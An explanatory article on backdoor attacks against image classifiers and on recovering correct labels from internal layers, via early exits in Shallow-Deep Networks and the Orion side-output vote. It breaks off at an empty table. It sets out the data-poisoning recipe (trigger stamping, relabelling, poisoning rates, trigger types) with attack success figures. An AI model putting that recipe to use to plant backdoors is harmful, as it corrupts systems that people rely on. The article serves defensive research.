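# Backdoored image classifiers and the recovery of correct predictions from their internal layers

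## How poisoned training data plant a backdoor in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label, such as "truck" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in such a network during training and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. A backdoored network classifies ordinary images about as accurately as one without a backdoor. When it receives a triggered input (a test image that carries the trigger), it returns the target class, a label the attacker chose beforehand.

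Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a traffic-sign detector to label stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The note covers only a small part of the sign, so a person would still recognise it as a stop sign. The network receives that same visual evidence along with the trigger, so a defender might be able to recover the correct label.

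### Layers, activations and confidence scores

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. Layer i computes

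a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_0 is the image itself, w_i the weights, b_i the constants and φ the non-linear function. The numbers a_i are the layer's activations. In convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, a layer slides small blocks of weights (filters) across the image, so that one filter responds to the same edge or colour wherever it lies. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes.

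The last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive scores that sum to 1. The network returns the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. High confidence, such as the 95% for the stop sign with the Post-it, means only that the weights give one class a much higher score than the others for this input.

Training sets the network's weights by running labelled images through it, measuring with a loss function how far its scores are from the labels, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. Data poisoning exploits the fact that this procedure treats every label as correct.

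### Stamping and relabelling

The standard recipe has four steps:

1. The attacker picks some of the training images at random, often 1% to 5% of them.
2. The attacker stamps the trigger on each one.
3. The attacker changes the label of each one to the target class.
4. Training runs as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

For a trigger that sits on top of the image, the stamping in step 2 is a short formula:

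x' = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern and m is a mask, an array of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry per pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and where m is 0.2 the pattern is a faint overlay. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of two losses, one over the clean images with their true labels and one over the stamped images with the target label. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks to find out which of the attacker's choices matter most. They concluded in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* that the size of the trigger matters more than the share of images poisoned.

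Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a typical case in the appendix to *Orion*, a paper on detecting triggered inputs from a network's internal predictions. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The trigger was a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the bottom right corner, so m is 1 on 25 of the 1,024 pixels (2.4%) and 0 elsewhere. They poisoned 2,500 training images, 5% of the training set, and relabelled them as class 1, "automobile" in the usual numbering. Then they trained a VGG-16, a common convolutional network, from scratch. It classified 91.34% of clean test images correctly and assigned 97.94% of triggered inputs to the target class. If the second rate is taken over the 9,000 test images that are not automobiles, the network classified about 8,800 of them as automobiles when the trigger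 was added.

### Why training learns the trigger and clean tests miss it

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs, so poisoning a random 5% of the training set alters about 250 of them. The training set then holds about 4,750 frogs labeled "frog" and 250 labeled "automobile". Only the white square distinguishes the two groups, and it looks the same in every poisoned image, so a filter can easily learn to detect it. Weights that raise the automobile score in response to the square reduce the loss on all 2,500 poisoned images and barely affect the loss on clean images, which have no square.

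Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) support this account with experiments in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They reproduced the standard attack on CIFAR-10 and found that it needed only about 75 mislabelled images, 0.15% of the training set, to succeed. When they instead stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, leaving the labels correct, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. An automobile with a white square is still easy to recognise as an automobile, so learning the square does little to reduce the training loss. When they altered the images to make them hard to classify, the attack worked again. They also tracked the loss on 300 of these altered images during training. It was as low as on clean images or lower when the trigger was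 present, but stayed high to the end when the trigger was removed, which shows that the network had not learned to classify the images by their content.

Gu and colleagues suggest thinking of a backdoored classifier as two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other checks for the trigger, and a final step outputs the attacker's chosen label if the trigger is found. The attacker can't actually add a second network, since the user usually specifies the architecture, but training can find weights that make one network do both jobs. A test on clean images exercises only the ordinary classifier. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, which covered all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of images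 containing the trigger.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, another standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without poisoning and measured 94.7% accuracy on clean images. When they added a patch trigger to 0.3% of the training images, about 150 of them, the network classified every triggered input as the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was still 94.7%, so testing it on held-out clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

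Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons (single units of a layer, each producing one activation) in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks that were active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the other activations. If this held in general, activations deep in the network would still encode the original sign, alongside a few that override it. But the finding comes from averages over many images in one family of networks, so it may not hold for every backdoor.

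### What the attacker and the defender can do

Papers on backdoors state a threat model, which lists what each side knows and can do. The weakest attacker commonly assumed can only insert images into the training data. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of the training set, including its labels, but knows nothing about the network or the training procedure. Such access is easy to get because the large image collections are crowdsourced. Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious training service that can change anything about the training, as long as it returns a network with the architecture the customer ordered and an accuracy the customer will accept. They also considered a tampered network in a public repository. After a user partly retrained their backdoored American sign classifier for Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

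In research on recovery, the defender usually has the trained network and can read its weights and activations, but does not know the trigger or the target class. The defender also has a clean reference set, a small collection of trustworthy labelled images. Huang and colleagues set its default size at 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. Researchers commonly assume that such a set is available, but someone who downloads a network from a public repository may have no images that match its training data.

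### The kinds of trigger

The white square is a patch trigger, and the attack is called BadNets after the paper that introduced it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended attack, which mixes the pattern faintly into the picture, with mask values well below 1. The paper reports success rates above 90% with a small number of poisoned images. Researchers use the name "blended" loosely. In many papers the pattern covers the whole image, whereas Huang and colleagues blend a 5 by 5 patch at 20% opacity.

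WaNet bends the whole image slightly along a smooth random field, which people rarely notice. It adds no pattern, so the mask formula no longer applies, and the altered image is written as x' = T(x) for some general transformation T. In the input-dependent attack (IAD, or Input-Aware), a second network generates a different trigger for every image. The attacker also trains the classifier on images that carry another image's trigger and keep their true labels, so that a trigger works only on the image it was generated for. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that defences which reconstruct the trigger from the network work well against reusable patches but poorly against triggers of this kind.

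TaCT is source-specific, meaning that the trigger works only on images of one class. To achieve this, the attacker adds images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the feature-hidden attack, the attacker designs the trigger so that images carrying it produce activations similar to those of clean images. Clean-label attacks, such as the one by Turner and colleagues, change no labels, so a person who inspects the training data finds nothing mislabelled. The attacker distorts images from the target class just enough to make them hard to learn, then adds the trigger.

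Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with six of these attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | white 5 × 5 patch | 5% | 97.94% | 91.34% |
| Blended | 5 × 5 patch at 20% opacity | 5% | 85.88% | 90.89% |
| WaNet | slight warp of the whole image | 10% | 97.45% | 90.78% |
| Input-dependent (IAD) | generated for each image | 10% | 99.39% | 93.58% |
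| Source-specific (TaCT) | 5 × 5 patch, one source class | 5% | 94.40% | 92.22% |
| Feature-hidden | generated, whole image | 10% | 99.69% | 86.26% |

The feature-hidden attack has the highest success rate, but its clean accuracy is about five points lower than that of the plain patch. A customer who knows what accuracy a VGG-16 should reach on CIFAR-10 might well become suspicious.

Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the activations and the weights. They found a similar trade-off throughout, with every family of attacks conspicuous in at least one of the three. Patch and blended triggers alter the image little but leave large traces in activations and weights. Adaptive attacks, which aim to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, leave smaller traces there but are unreliable. One succeeded on 92.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with 0.3%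 of the data poisoned, but on only 30.1% with 5% poisoned. This is mildly good news for defences that work on activations, since the attacks that are easiest to carry out are also the most visible there.

### Three rates

Write f for the classifier together with whatever defence surrounds it, y for an image's true label and t for the target class. Then:

- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y on images without the trigger.
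- Attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) = t, over images with y ≠ t.
- Recovered accuracy is the probability that f(T(x)) = y, over the same images.

The condition y ≠ t matters because labelling an automobile "automobile" is not a success for the attacker. Turner and colleagues include this condition in their definition, but not every paper does. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class, which is their true label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, calls this robust accuracy, and other papers call it poisoned accuracy or label recovery accuracy.

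The classifier gives each triggered input one label, which cannot be both the target class and the original class. The attack success rate and recovered accuracy therefore sum to at most 1, as Wu and colleagues point out. In the worked example, the undefended network has an attack success rate of 97.94%, so its recovered accuracy can be at most 2.06%. The sum is below 1 when some triggered inputs get a label that is neither the target class nor the original class.

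A crude defence could remove "automobile" from the possible answers and always return the highest-scoring of the other nine classes. This would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but recovered accuracy could still be anything, because it depends on whether the original class scores highest among those nine. A frog with a white square might be classified as a frog or as a ship. The defence would also mislabel every real automobile, lowering clean accuracy by about ten points.

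Real defences leave such a gap too. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences and measured how far the two rates fell short of summing to 1. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew through GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They attribute this to the number of classes, since more classes mean more ways to be wrong. That is probably part of the reason, but their unpoisoned networks also reach only 71% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, and a network that misclassifies four clean images in ten is unlikely to do better on triggered ones. Low clean accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, though, because clean accuracy on GTSRB is 98%, higher than on CIFAR-10, and the shortfall is still larger. A recovered accuracy of 55% would be poor on GTSRB but very good on Tiny ImageNet, so recovered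 accuracy is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

### Reject, repair or recover

A defender who suspects a backdoor in a trained network can reject suspicious inputs, repair the network, or leave it unchanged and try to recover the original class of each triggered input.

Rejecting a suspicious image is enough where refusal does no harm. A door with face recognition, for example, can stay shut until the visitor shows a badge. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that rejection fails for a traffic-sign reader in a car. If somebody has put a sticker on a stop sign, the car needs the right label to drive safely, and discarding the image does not provide it. False alarms are a further problem. Huang and colleagues set their detector to pass 95% of the clean reference images, so it flags about one clean image in twenty. Stickers that act as triggers are presumably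 rare on real roads, so nearly all the signs such a system rejected would be genuine and unaltered.

Repair means changing the weights until the trigger no longer works, for instance by retraining on clean images or removing neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. A successful repair removes the problem for every later input. However, repair requires computing power, clean data and permission to modify the network, and it can do damage that the usual metrics don't show. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a recent repair method to a network with an input-dependent backdoor on CIFAR-100. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy, depending on the run. With a hundred classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers the average by only a quarter of a point,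 which gains in other classes can easily offset. Song and colleagues also cite studies in which backdoors that repair had apparently suppressed later returned.

Recovery aims to classify triggered images correctly without rejecting them or repairing the network. A recovery method can take the prediction from an earlier layer, as early exits do, or correct the activations before the remaining layers process them. However, the compromised network stays in service, and the method must change the outcome for triggered images without changing it for clean ones. Unlike rejection and repair, recovery also requires that enough information about the original class remain at the point where the method intervenes.

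Backdoor defences of any kind may not work well outside the laboratory. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported running time. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which only one method brought attack success close to zero on ImageNet-1K and kept the network usable. That method screens the data before training, so it cannot help someone who receives a finished network. The team ran every defence at its default settings and concedes that tuning would probably have improved several.

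Their list of the usual performance measures includes clean accuracy, attack success rate and certified accuracy, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, but not recovered accuracy. For many published defences, we therefore know how often the classifier stopped giving the attacker's label, but not how often it gave the correct one instead.

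## Early exits from a backdoored VGG-16 network

In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2019), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras mainly studied how much computation image classifiers waste on easy pictures. They attached small classifiers to the hidden layers of standard networks and compared the predictions at several depths. When they did this to a VGG-16 with a backdoor, the predictions from the middle of the network were mostly right on triggered inputs, although the final prediction was almost always the attacker's label. Returning an earlier prediction raised the share of correct answers on triggered inputs from 12% to 84%.

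Kaya, Hong and Dumitras describe the test in only two paragraphs, but the idea of recovering the original class from a network's earlier outputs starts there. Huang and colleagues later presented *Orion*, which restores labels by a vote among similar small classifiers, as the first method to recover labels without modifying the images or the network, although Kaya and colleagues had arguably done that four years earlier.

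### Six classifiers on a frozen network

An internal classifier is a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations of one hidden layer. Kaya and colleagues call a network with several of these a Shallow-Deep Network. They attached six internal classifiers after the layers where the network has completed closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the arithmetic operations it performs per image. The converted network therefore makes seven predictions for each image, six internal ones and the usual final one.

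Each internal classifier first shrinks the layer's output by pooling. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for every filter, and it may have hundreds of filters, so a classifier that used all these numbers directly would need a very large table of weights. Pooling divides each grid into blocks and replaces each block with one number, either the largest activation in the block (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). In an earlier version of the work, Kaya and Dumitras (2018), in *How to Stop Off-the-Shelf Deep Neural Networks from Overthinking*, found that neither kind was consistently better. They mixed the two:

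pooled output = α · max + (1 − α) · average

Training sets the mixing proportion α separately for each internal classifier.

A single fully connected layer follows the pooling. For each class, it multiplies every pooled number by a weight and adds up the results, and softmax turns the sums into scores. Suppose a layer has 256 filters, each with an 8 by 8 grid, for a total of 16,384 activations. Pooling each grid down to 4 by 4 leaves 4,096 numbers, so ten classes need 40,960 weights and ten constants. This is a small addition to a VGG-16, which has about 15 million weights. Kaya and Dumitras found that the added classifiers made no visible difference to the computation per image, which was 0.6 billion operations with or without them.

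Such a simple classifier can't do much image recognition of its own. If it predicts "truck" correctly, the layers below it have already done most of the recognition, and their activations contain evidence for "truck" that the classifier can use by computing one weighted sum per class.

Kaya and colleagues trained the internal classifiers in two ways. In the first, which they call IC-only training, they froze the weights of an already trained network and trained only the internal classifiers. In the second, they trained the whole network and the internal classifiers together from scratch, using a weighted sum of all seven losses. They used IC-only training for the backdoor test. This leaves the network's final predictions unchanged, so the backdoor remains fully in place and any improvement has to come from the earlier outputs.

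Freezing the weights can reduce the accuracy of early exits. Ordinary training optimizes only the final prediction, so the early layers may not be much use to a classifier attached there. The effect varies by architecture. With average computation limited to a quarter of the usual amount, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after IC-only training and 76.2% after joint training. For an ordinary VGG-16, the figures were 84.0% and 85.4%. The VGG-16 was therefore a favourable network for a backdoor test with frozen weights, and the same method might have recovered fewer correct predictions from a ResNet.

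### Overthinking, wasteful and destructive

Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks an image when one of its internal classifiers already predicts the correct label. Let F_i(x) be the list of class scores from internal classifier i for image x, and let ŷ_i be the class with the highest score. Let F_final(x) and ŷ_final be the last layer's class scores and predicted class, and let y be the true label. The network overthinks x if ŷ_i = y for at least one i.

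Often the final prediction is correct too, and the network has only wasted some computation. Overthinking is destructive when an internal prediction is right and the final one is wrong:

ŷ_i = y for some i, but ŷ_final ≠ y

On ordinary photographs from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the first of six internal classifiers in a VGG-16 correctly classified about 24% of the test images. For another 47%, one of the other five was the first to be right. Only the final layer got a further 4% right, and none of the seven predictions was right for the remaining 25%. If the network could stop at the first correct prediction for every image, the average computation would fall by 43%. Images that the first classifier recognised tended to be typical examples of their class, while those that needed more layers were less typical, for instance because the subject was small or partly hidden.

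The final layer of this network misclassified 41% of the test images. For about two in five of these errors (16% of all test images), at least one internal classifier predicted the correct label. In 46 cases, only the first internal classifier did. One misclassified image showed a banana with its top exposed, which the final layer labelled as ice cream. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction indicated that the first internal classifier relied on the banana's overall shape and the final layer on the exposed top.

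These counts are somewhat generous because an image counts as recognised if any of seven predictions is right, and seven guesses will include the correct label more often than one. To benefit from the correct predictions, a user would also need a way to tell them from the wrong ones without knowing the true label.

### The trigger takes effect late

Kaya and colleagues used the kind of backdoor attack that Gu and colleagues had introduced. They backdoored a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with a small white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. The network classified 92% of clean images correctly, about one percentage point less than their VGG-16 without a backdoor. Of the triggered images, it labelled 98% "dog" and classified 12% correctly.

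Those last two percentages add up to 110%, so the test must have included pictures of dogs, for which "dog" is both the target class and the right answer. Dogs make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and without them the 12% would fall to almost zero. Recovered accuracy leaves out images of the target class, so the shares of correct predictions in this experiment don't exactly measure it.

Kaya and colleagues then froze the backdoored network, trained the six internal classifiers and measured how many triggered inputs each one classified correctly:

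| Prediction | Approximate share of the computation | Correct on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth internal classifier | 60% | 87% |
| Fifth internal classifier | 75% | 76% |
| Sixth internal classifier | 90% | 38% |
| Final layer | 100% | 12% |

They give no figures for the first three internal classifiers, but report that the attack had minimal success before the fourth.

The white square had little influence on the predicted class until the network had done more than half of its computation, although filters in the first layer can already respond to it. The share of correct predictions then fell quickly, by 38 points between the fifth and sixth classifiers alone. After 60% of the computation, a single fully connected layer could still predict the original class from the activations for 87% of the triggered inputs.

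That is five points below the network's clean accuracy. The trigger may not cause the whole gap, because an internal classifier could well be a little less accurate than the final layer on clean images too. Kaya and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of the fourth internal classifier in this backdoored network, which we would need to separate the two effects.

They conclude that backdoor attacks exploit the destructive effect of overthinking. The pattern fits their definition, since the internal predictions are right and the final one is wrong. But any backdoor that acts late in the network would fit it, whatever the cause, and the causes here seem to differ. The prediction changed from banana to ice cream because the later layers responded to a misleading detail in an unusual photograph. In the backdoored network, training on the attacker's mislabelled images had produced weights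 that changed the answer to "dog" whenever the square appeared. The comparison was still useful because it suggested that a remedy for ordinary overthinking might also work against a backdoor.

### The confidence rule

The remedy was an early exit, returning an internal classifier's prediction instead of running the rest of the network. Someone who has just downloaded a network doesn't know at what depth a trigger starts to change the prediction, or whether there is a trigger at all, so they couldn't know to stop every image at the fourth internal classifier, as the table would suggest. Stopping every clean image there, at 60% of the computation, would also lose any accuracy the later layers add.

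Kaya and colleagues therefore let the exit depend on the image. After each internal classifier, they compare its highest class score with a threshold q. If the score exceeds q, they return that class and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise the image continues to the next classifier. If none of the seven predictions exceeds the threshold, they return whichever had the highest score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a truck carries the white square and the threshold is 0.8:

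1. The first internal classifier predicts "truck" with a score of 0.55. This is below 0.8, so the image continues.
2. The second predicts "truck" with 0.72, and the image continues.
3. The third predicts "truck" with 0.86. The rule returns "truck" and stops, after about 45% of the computation.

The final layer would have returned "dog", perhaps with a score of 0.99, but it never runs.

The rule can also fail. Suppose the truck is partly hidden behind a wall, so the first four classifiers predict "truck" but with scores of 0.40, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.70. The trigger then begins to take effect, and the fifth and sixth classifiers predict "dog" with scores of 0.65 and 0.90, so the rule returns "dog". The four correct predictions go unused because none of their scores was high enough. Falling back on the highest score would rarely help with such an image, since a backdoored network tends to give the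 target class a very high score at the end.

With a threshold of 0.8, the backdoored VGG-16 classified 84% of triggered inputs correctly, up from 12%. It labelled 17% of them "dog", down from 98%, and some of those inputs did show dogs. The rule did almost as well as the fourth internal classifier alone, which got 87% right, and it didn't require knowing that the fourth was a good place to stop.

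This success is a little surprising, because the same rule corrects only some of the natural images affected by destructive overthinking. When an internal classifier labelled such an image correctly, its average score was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Most of these images therefore don't reach the threshold before later layers misclassify them. On Tiny ImageNet, early exits raised the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 with frozen weights from 58.6% to 60.4% at best, although a perfect choice among the seven predictions would have reached about 75%.

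A likely explanation is that the natural failures are confusing pictures, whereas most triggered inputs are ordinary pictures with a square in the corner. In layers before the square affects the prediction, an internal classifier can be as confident about a truck with a square as about any other truck. It also helps that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is easy for a VGG-16. On a harder task, more images would need the later layers, where the trigger controls the prediction.

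### Choosing the threshold

In 2018, Kaya and Dumitras measured confidence by the entropy of the class scores, −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the score of class j. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all of the score and rises as the scores spread out, so an image left the network when the entropy fell below a threshold. The 2019 version uses the highest score instead, which is simpler. Kaya and colleagues say that a better confidence measure could improve the results.

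In ordinary use, a high threshold keeps accuracy close to that of the original network because fewer images exit early. For triggered inputs, the same setting is riskier, because each further layer brings the image closer to the point where the trigger determines the prediction. With a threshold near 1, few images would exit early, and the share of correct answers on triggered inputs would drop back towards 12%. A threshold near zero would make every image exit at the first internal classifier, which is usually the least accurate.

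The best threshold for triggered inputs lies somewhere in between, but a defender can't find it without having some triggered inputs. To save computation, Kaya and colleagues used a small set of unlabelled images to choose a threshold that met a given computing budget. This method requires no knowledge of a trigger, but the threshold it selects isn't guaranteed to work well against a backdoor. They report results for the backdoored network only at a threshold of 0.8, so it is unclear how much a somewhat higher or lower threshold would have changed the results.

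### The data behind the internal classifiers

According to the paper, the internal classifiers were trained on the training set. For the backdoored network, it does not specify whether this was the clean CIFAR-10 set or the poisoned one that created the backdoor, and the interpretation of the 84% depends on which was used.

If the internal classifiers were trained on the poisoned set, their training data included images with a white square and the label "dog", and learning to connect the two would have lowered their loss. Pooling would not necessarily hide a square that is always in the same corner, because the grid keeps a rough record of position. A result of 87% at the fourth classifier would then be strong evidence that the backdoor acts late, because the simple classifiers mostly did not learn the trigger even though training favored it.

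If the internal classifiers were trained only on clean images, it is less surprising that the trigger had little effect on their early predictions. The activations might already have contained a clear signal of the square that the classifiers had not learned to use. Recovery would still be useful, since the defender needs only the right label, but the experiment would provide less evidence about where in the network the trigger becomes detectable.

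The choice also determines who could use the method. A customer who outsources training, as in Gu and colleagues' scenario, may have only a small set of trustworthy images. If Kaya and colleagues trained on all 50,000 clean images, they used 100 times as many as the 500 that Huang and colleagues give their defender by default. Internal classifiers trained on fewer images would probably be less accurate on both clean and triggered inputs.

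### One network and one trigger

The evidence comes from one VGG-16, one dataset and one trigger. Kaya and colleagues do not report the size of the square, the share of training images they poisoned, or how much the results varied over repeated runs. A fixed patch in a fixed corner is the simplest kind of trigger. Their results alone don't show whether the correct label could be recovered as well with a faint pattern over the whole image, a warp, or a trigger that differs from image to image.

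The most important missing number is the backdoored network's clean accuracy at the 0.8 threshold. The 92% is the accuracy of its final layer, but many clean images exit before that layer. A defence that gets 84% of triggered inputs right would be much less attractive if clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, because nearly all the images a classifier receives in normal use are clean.

Their results for an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, also with frozen weights, give a rough idea of what to expect:

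| Limit on average computation | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Full network, no early exits | 93.1% |
| At most 75% | 93.2% |
| At most 50% | 92.8% |
| At most 25% | 84.0% |

Halving this network's computation with early exits barely lowers its accuracy, but cutting it to a quarter lowers accuracy by nine points. The backdoored network probably behaves similarly, since its accuracy on clean images is nearly the same. But Kaya and colleagues do not report how much computation it used at a threshold of 0.8, so we can't tell which row of the table applies. It would also be premature to find the table reassuring because the threshold that gave 84% may not be the one that suits clean images.

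They also did not test an attacker who expects early exits. In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later built a backdoor that acts only after the user adds internal classifiers to the network, even if the user trained those classifiers on clean data.

### The confusion score

The confidence rule considers one prediction at a time. Kaya and colleagues also proposed a score that uses all seven together, on the grounds that disagreement between the internal and final predictions is a sign of error. For each internal classifier they take the L1 distance between its class scores and the final ones, which means subtracting the two lists class by class and adding up the sizes of the differences. The confusion score is the sum of these distances:

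C(x) = Σ_i ‖F_final(x) − F_i(x)‖₁

In an invented example with three classes, an internal classifier gives a triggered truck image scores of 0.86 for "truck", 0.04 for "dog" and 0.10 for "ship", while the final layer gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The absolute differences are 0.85, 0.94 and 0.09, so the distance between the two predictions is 1.88. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when the two predictions each give a score of 1 to different classes. For a clean truck image with final scores of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, the same internal prediction would give a distance of 0.22. The sum of the distances for six internal classifiers can range from 0 to 12.

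Kaya and colleagues then subtract the average score on the training images and divide by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 means disagreement one standard deviation above that average. In the 2018 version, Kaya and Dumitras added up the distances between every pair of predictions. The later formula counts only disagreement with the final prediction, the kind that destructive overthinking produces.

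For an ordinary VGG-16 on clean Tiny ImageNet photographs, the confusion score averaged −0.29 when the final prediction was correct and 0.71 when it was wrong. The score separated errors from correct answers better than the final layer's confidence did. Of the 4,135 misclassified images, 980 (24%) had a higher confidence than the average correct prediction, but only 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction.

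The paper reports no confusion scores for the backdoored network, but triggered inputs should score high because several internal classifiers predict "truck" while the final layer predicts "dog". A difficult clean image can also score high if its internal and final predictions disagree, so a detector based on confusion alone would raise some false alarms. The score also doesn't show which prediction is right, so a defender who wants the original class still needs a rule for choosing among them.

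Researchers have since used such disagreement to detect triggered inputs. The detector by Huang and colleagues combines the same sum of L1 distances, called "consistency", with two other measures to tell triggered inputs from clean images that are just hard to classify. *TED++* (2025) builds on an earlier detector, TED, which follows an input's activations from layer to layer and compares them with those of known classes. Clean inputs stay near their own class throughout, whereas triggered inputs start near a harmless class and move towards the target class in the deeper layers.

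## Restoring labels by a vote among side outputs

The confidence rule that Kaya and colleagues used can ignore correct predictions made with low confidence, such as the four for the partly hidden truck. Orion, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2023, counts such predictions instead of requiring a confident one. It runs the whole network on every image and checks whether the earlier predictions disagree with the final one in a way typical of triggered inputs. If they do, it replaces the final label with the most common of the disagreeing predictions, which for the partly hidden truck would be "truck".

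Most of the paper is about detection, with only two paragraphs and a pair of charts on label recovery. Kaya and colleagues' early exits were one precedent for this recovery. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) was another, and had already inferred original classes from internal activations. Orion adds a recovery method that needs only a small clean reference set, with results for six kinds of attack rather than one.

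### Side outputs from a few hundred clean images

The defender in this scenario has downloaded a finished network from a provider who may have used any trigger and any amount of poisoned data. Huang and colleagues attach internal classifiers, which they call side nets, at equally spaced layers, and the class scores from these side nets are the side outputs. The design is nearly the same as Kaya and colleagues', with pooling that shrinks each filter's grid to at most 4 by 4. The defender freezes the original network and trains the side nets on only the clean reference set, so none of them can learn to connect the trigger with the target class.

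The reference sets are small at the default size of 1% of the training data: 500 images for CIFAR-10 (50 per class), about 392 for the traffic signs of GTSRB (an average of nine for each of the 43 classes), and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet (five per class). An internal classifier on a layer with 512 filters can have 8,192 inputs and therefore about 82,000 weights for ten classes. That is a lot to fit to 500 images, even with the altered copies that Huang and colleagues add. The classifier works as well as it does because the frozen layers have already learned useful features from the full training set.

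Adding the internal classifiers increases a VGG-16 from 15.3 to only 15.5 million parameters, and the check takes 1.7 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. A ResNet-56 for Tiny ImageNet grows proportionally more, from 0.9 to 1.5 million, because the network is small and each internal classifier needs weights for 200 classes.

Where the internal classifiers sit matters more than how much computation they add. If they are all in early layers, they are inaccurate on clean and triggered images alike, so they disagree with the final output on both. Classifiers placed only in late layers mostly agree with the final output, even on triggered images. In a test with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues got the best detection with four to six classifiers.

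### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose the network has n outputs, with n − 1 side outputs followed by the final one. Let F_i(x) be the list of class scores from output i for image x, and P_i(x) the class with the highest score. The first measure, consistency or Φ_c(x), is the sum of the L1 distances between each side output's scores and the final output's, as in Kaya and colleagues' confusion score. Despite its name, a high value means that the outputs are inconsistent. Difficult clean images can also get high values, so Huang and colleagues add two measures meant to separate them from triggered images.

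Stability compares each output with the next:

Φ_s(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} (1 − cos(F_i(x), F_{i+1}(x)))

The cosine of two lists of scores is 1 when they are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no class in common. Each term is therefore small when the scores change little from one output to the next and close to 1 when the prediction switches to a different class.

Determinacy adds up the confidence of the side outputs that disagree with the final label:

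Φ_d(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} max(F_i(x)) · 1[P_i(x) ≠ P_n(x)]

The last factor is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. Early classifiers that misclassify a difficult clean image tend to spread their scores over several classes, which keeps this sum low. On a triggered input, an early classifier can be confident about the original class while the final layer is confident about the target class.

The outlier score is a weighted sum of consistency, stability and determinacy, Φ = αΦ_c + βΦ_s + γΦ_d, with α : β : γ set to 1 : 2 : 6. Huang and colleagues chose these weights by first scaling the three measures, which have different typical sizes, to have the same average on clean images, then giving consistency and determinacy twice the weight of stability.

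An invented example with three classes shows how the score works. A picture of a truck carries a trigger whose target class is "dog", and the network has six side outputs:

| Output | Truck | Car | Dog | L1 distance to final output | 1 − cosine with next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
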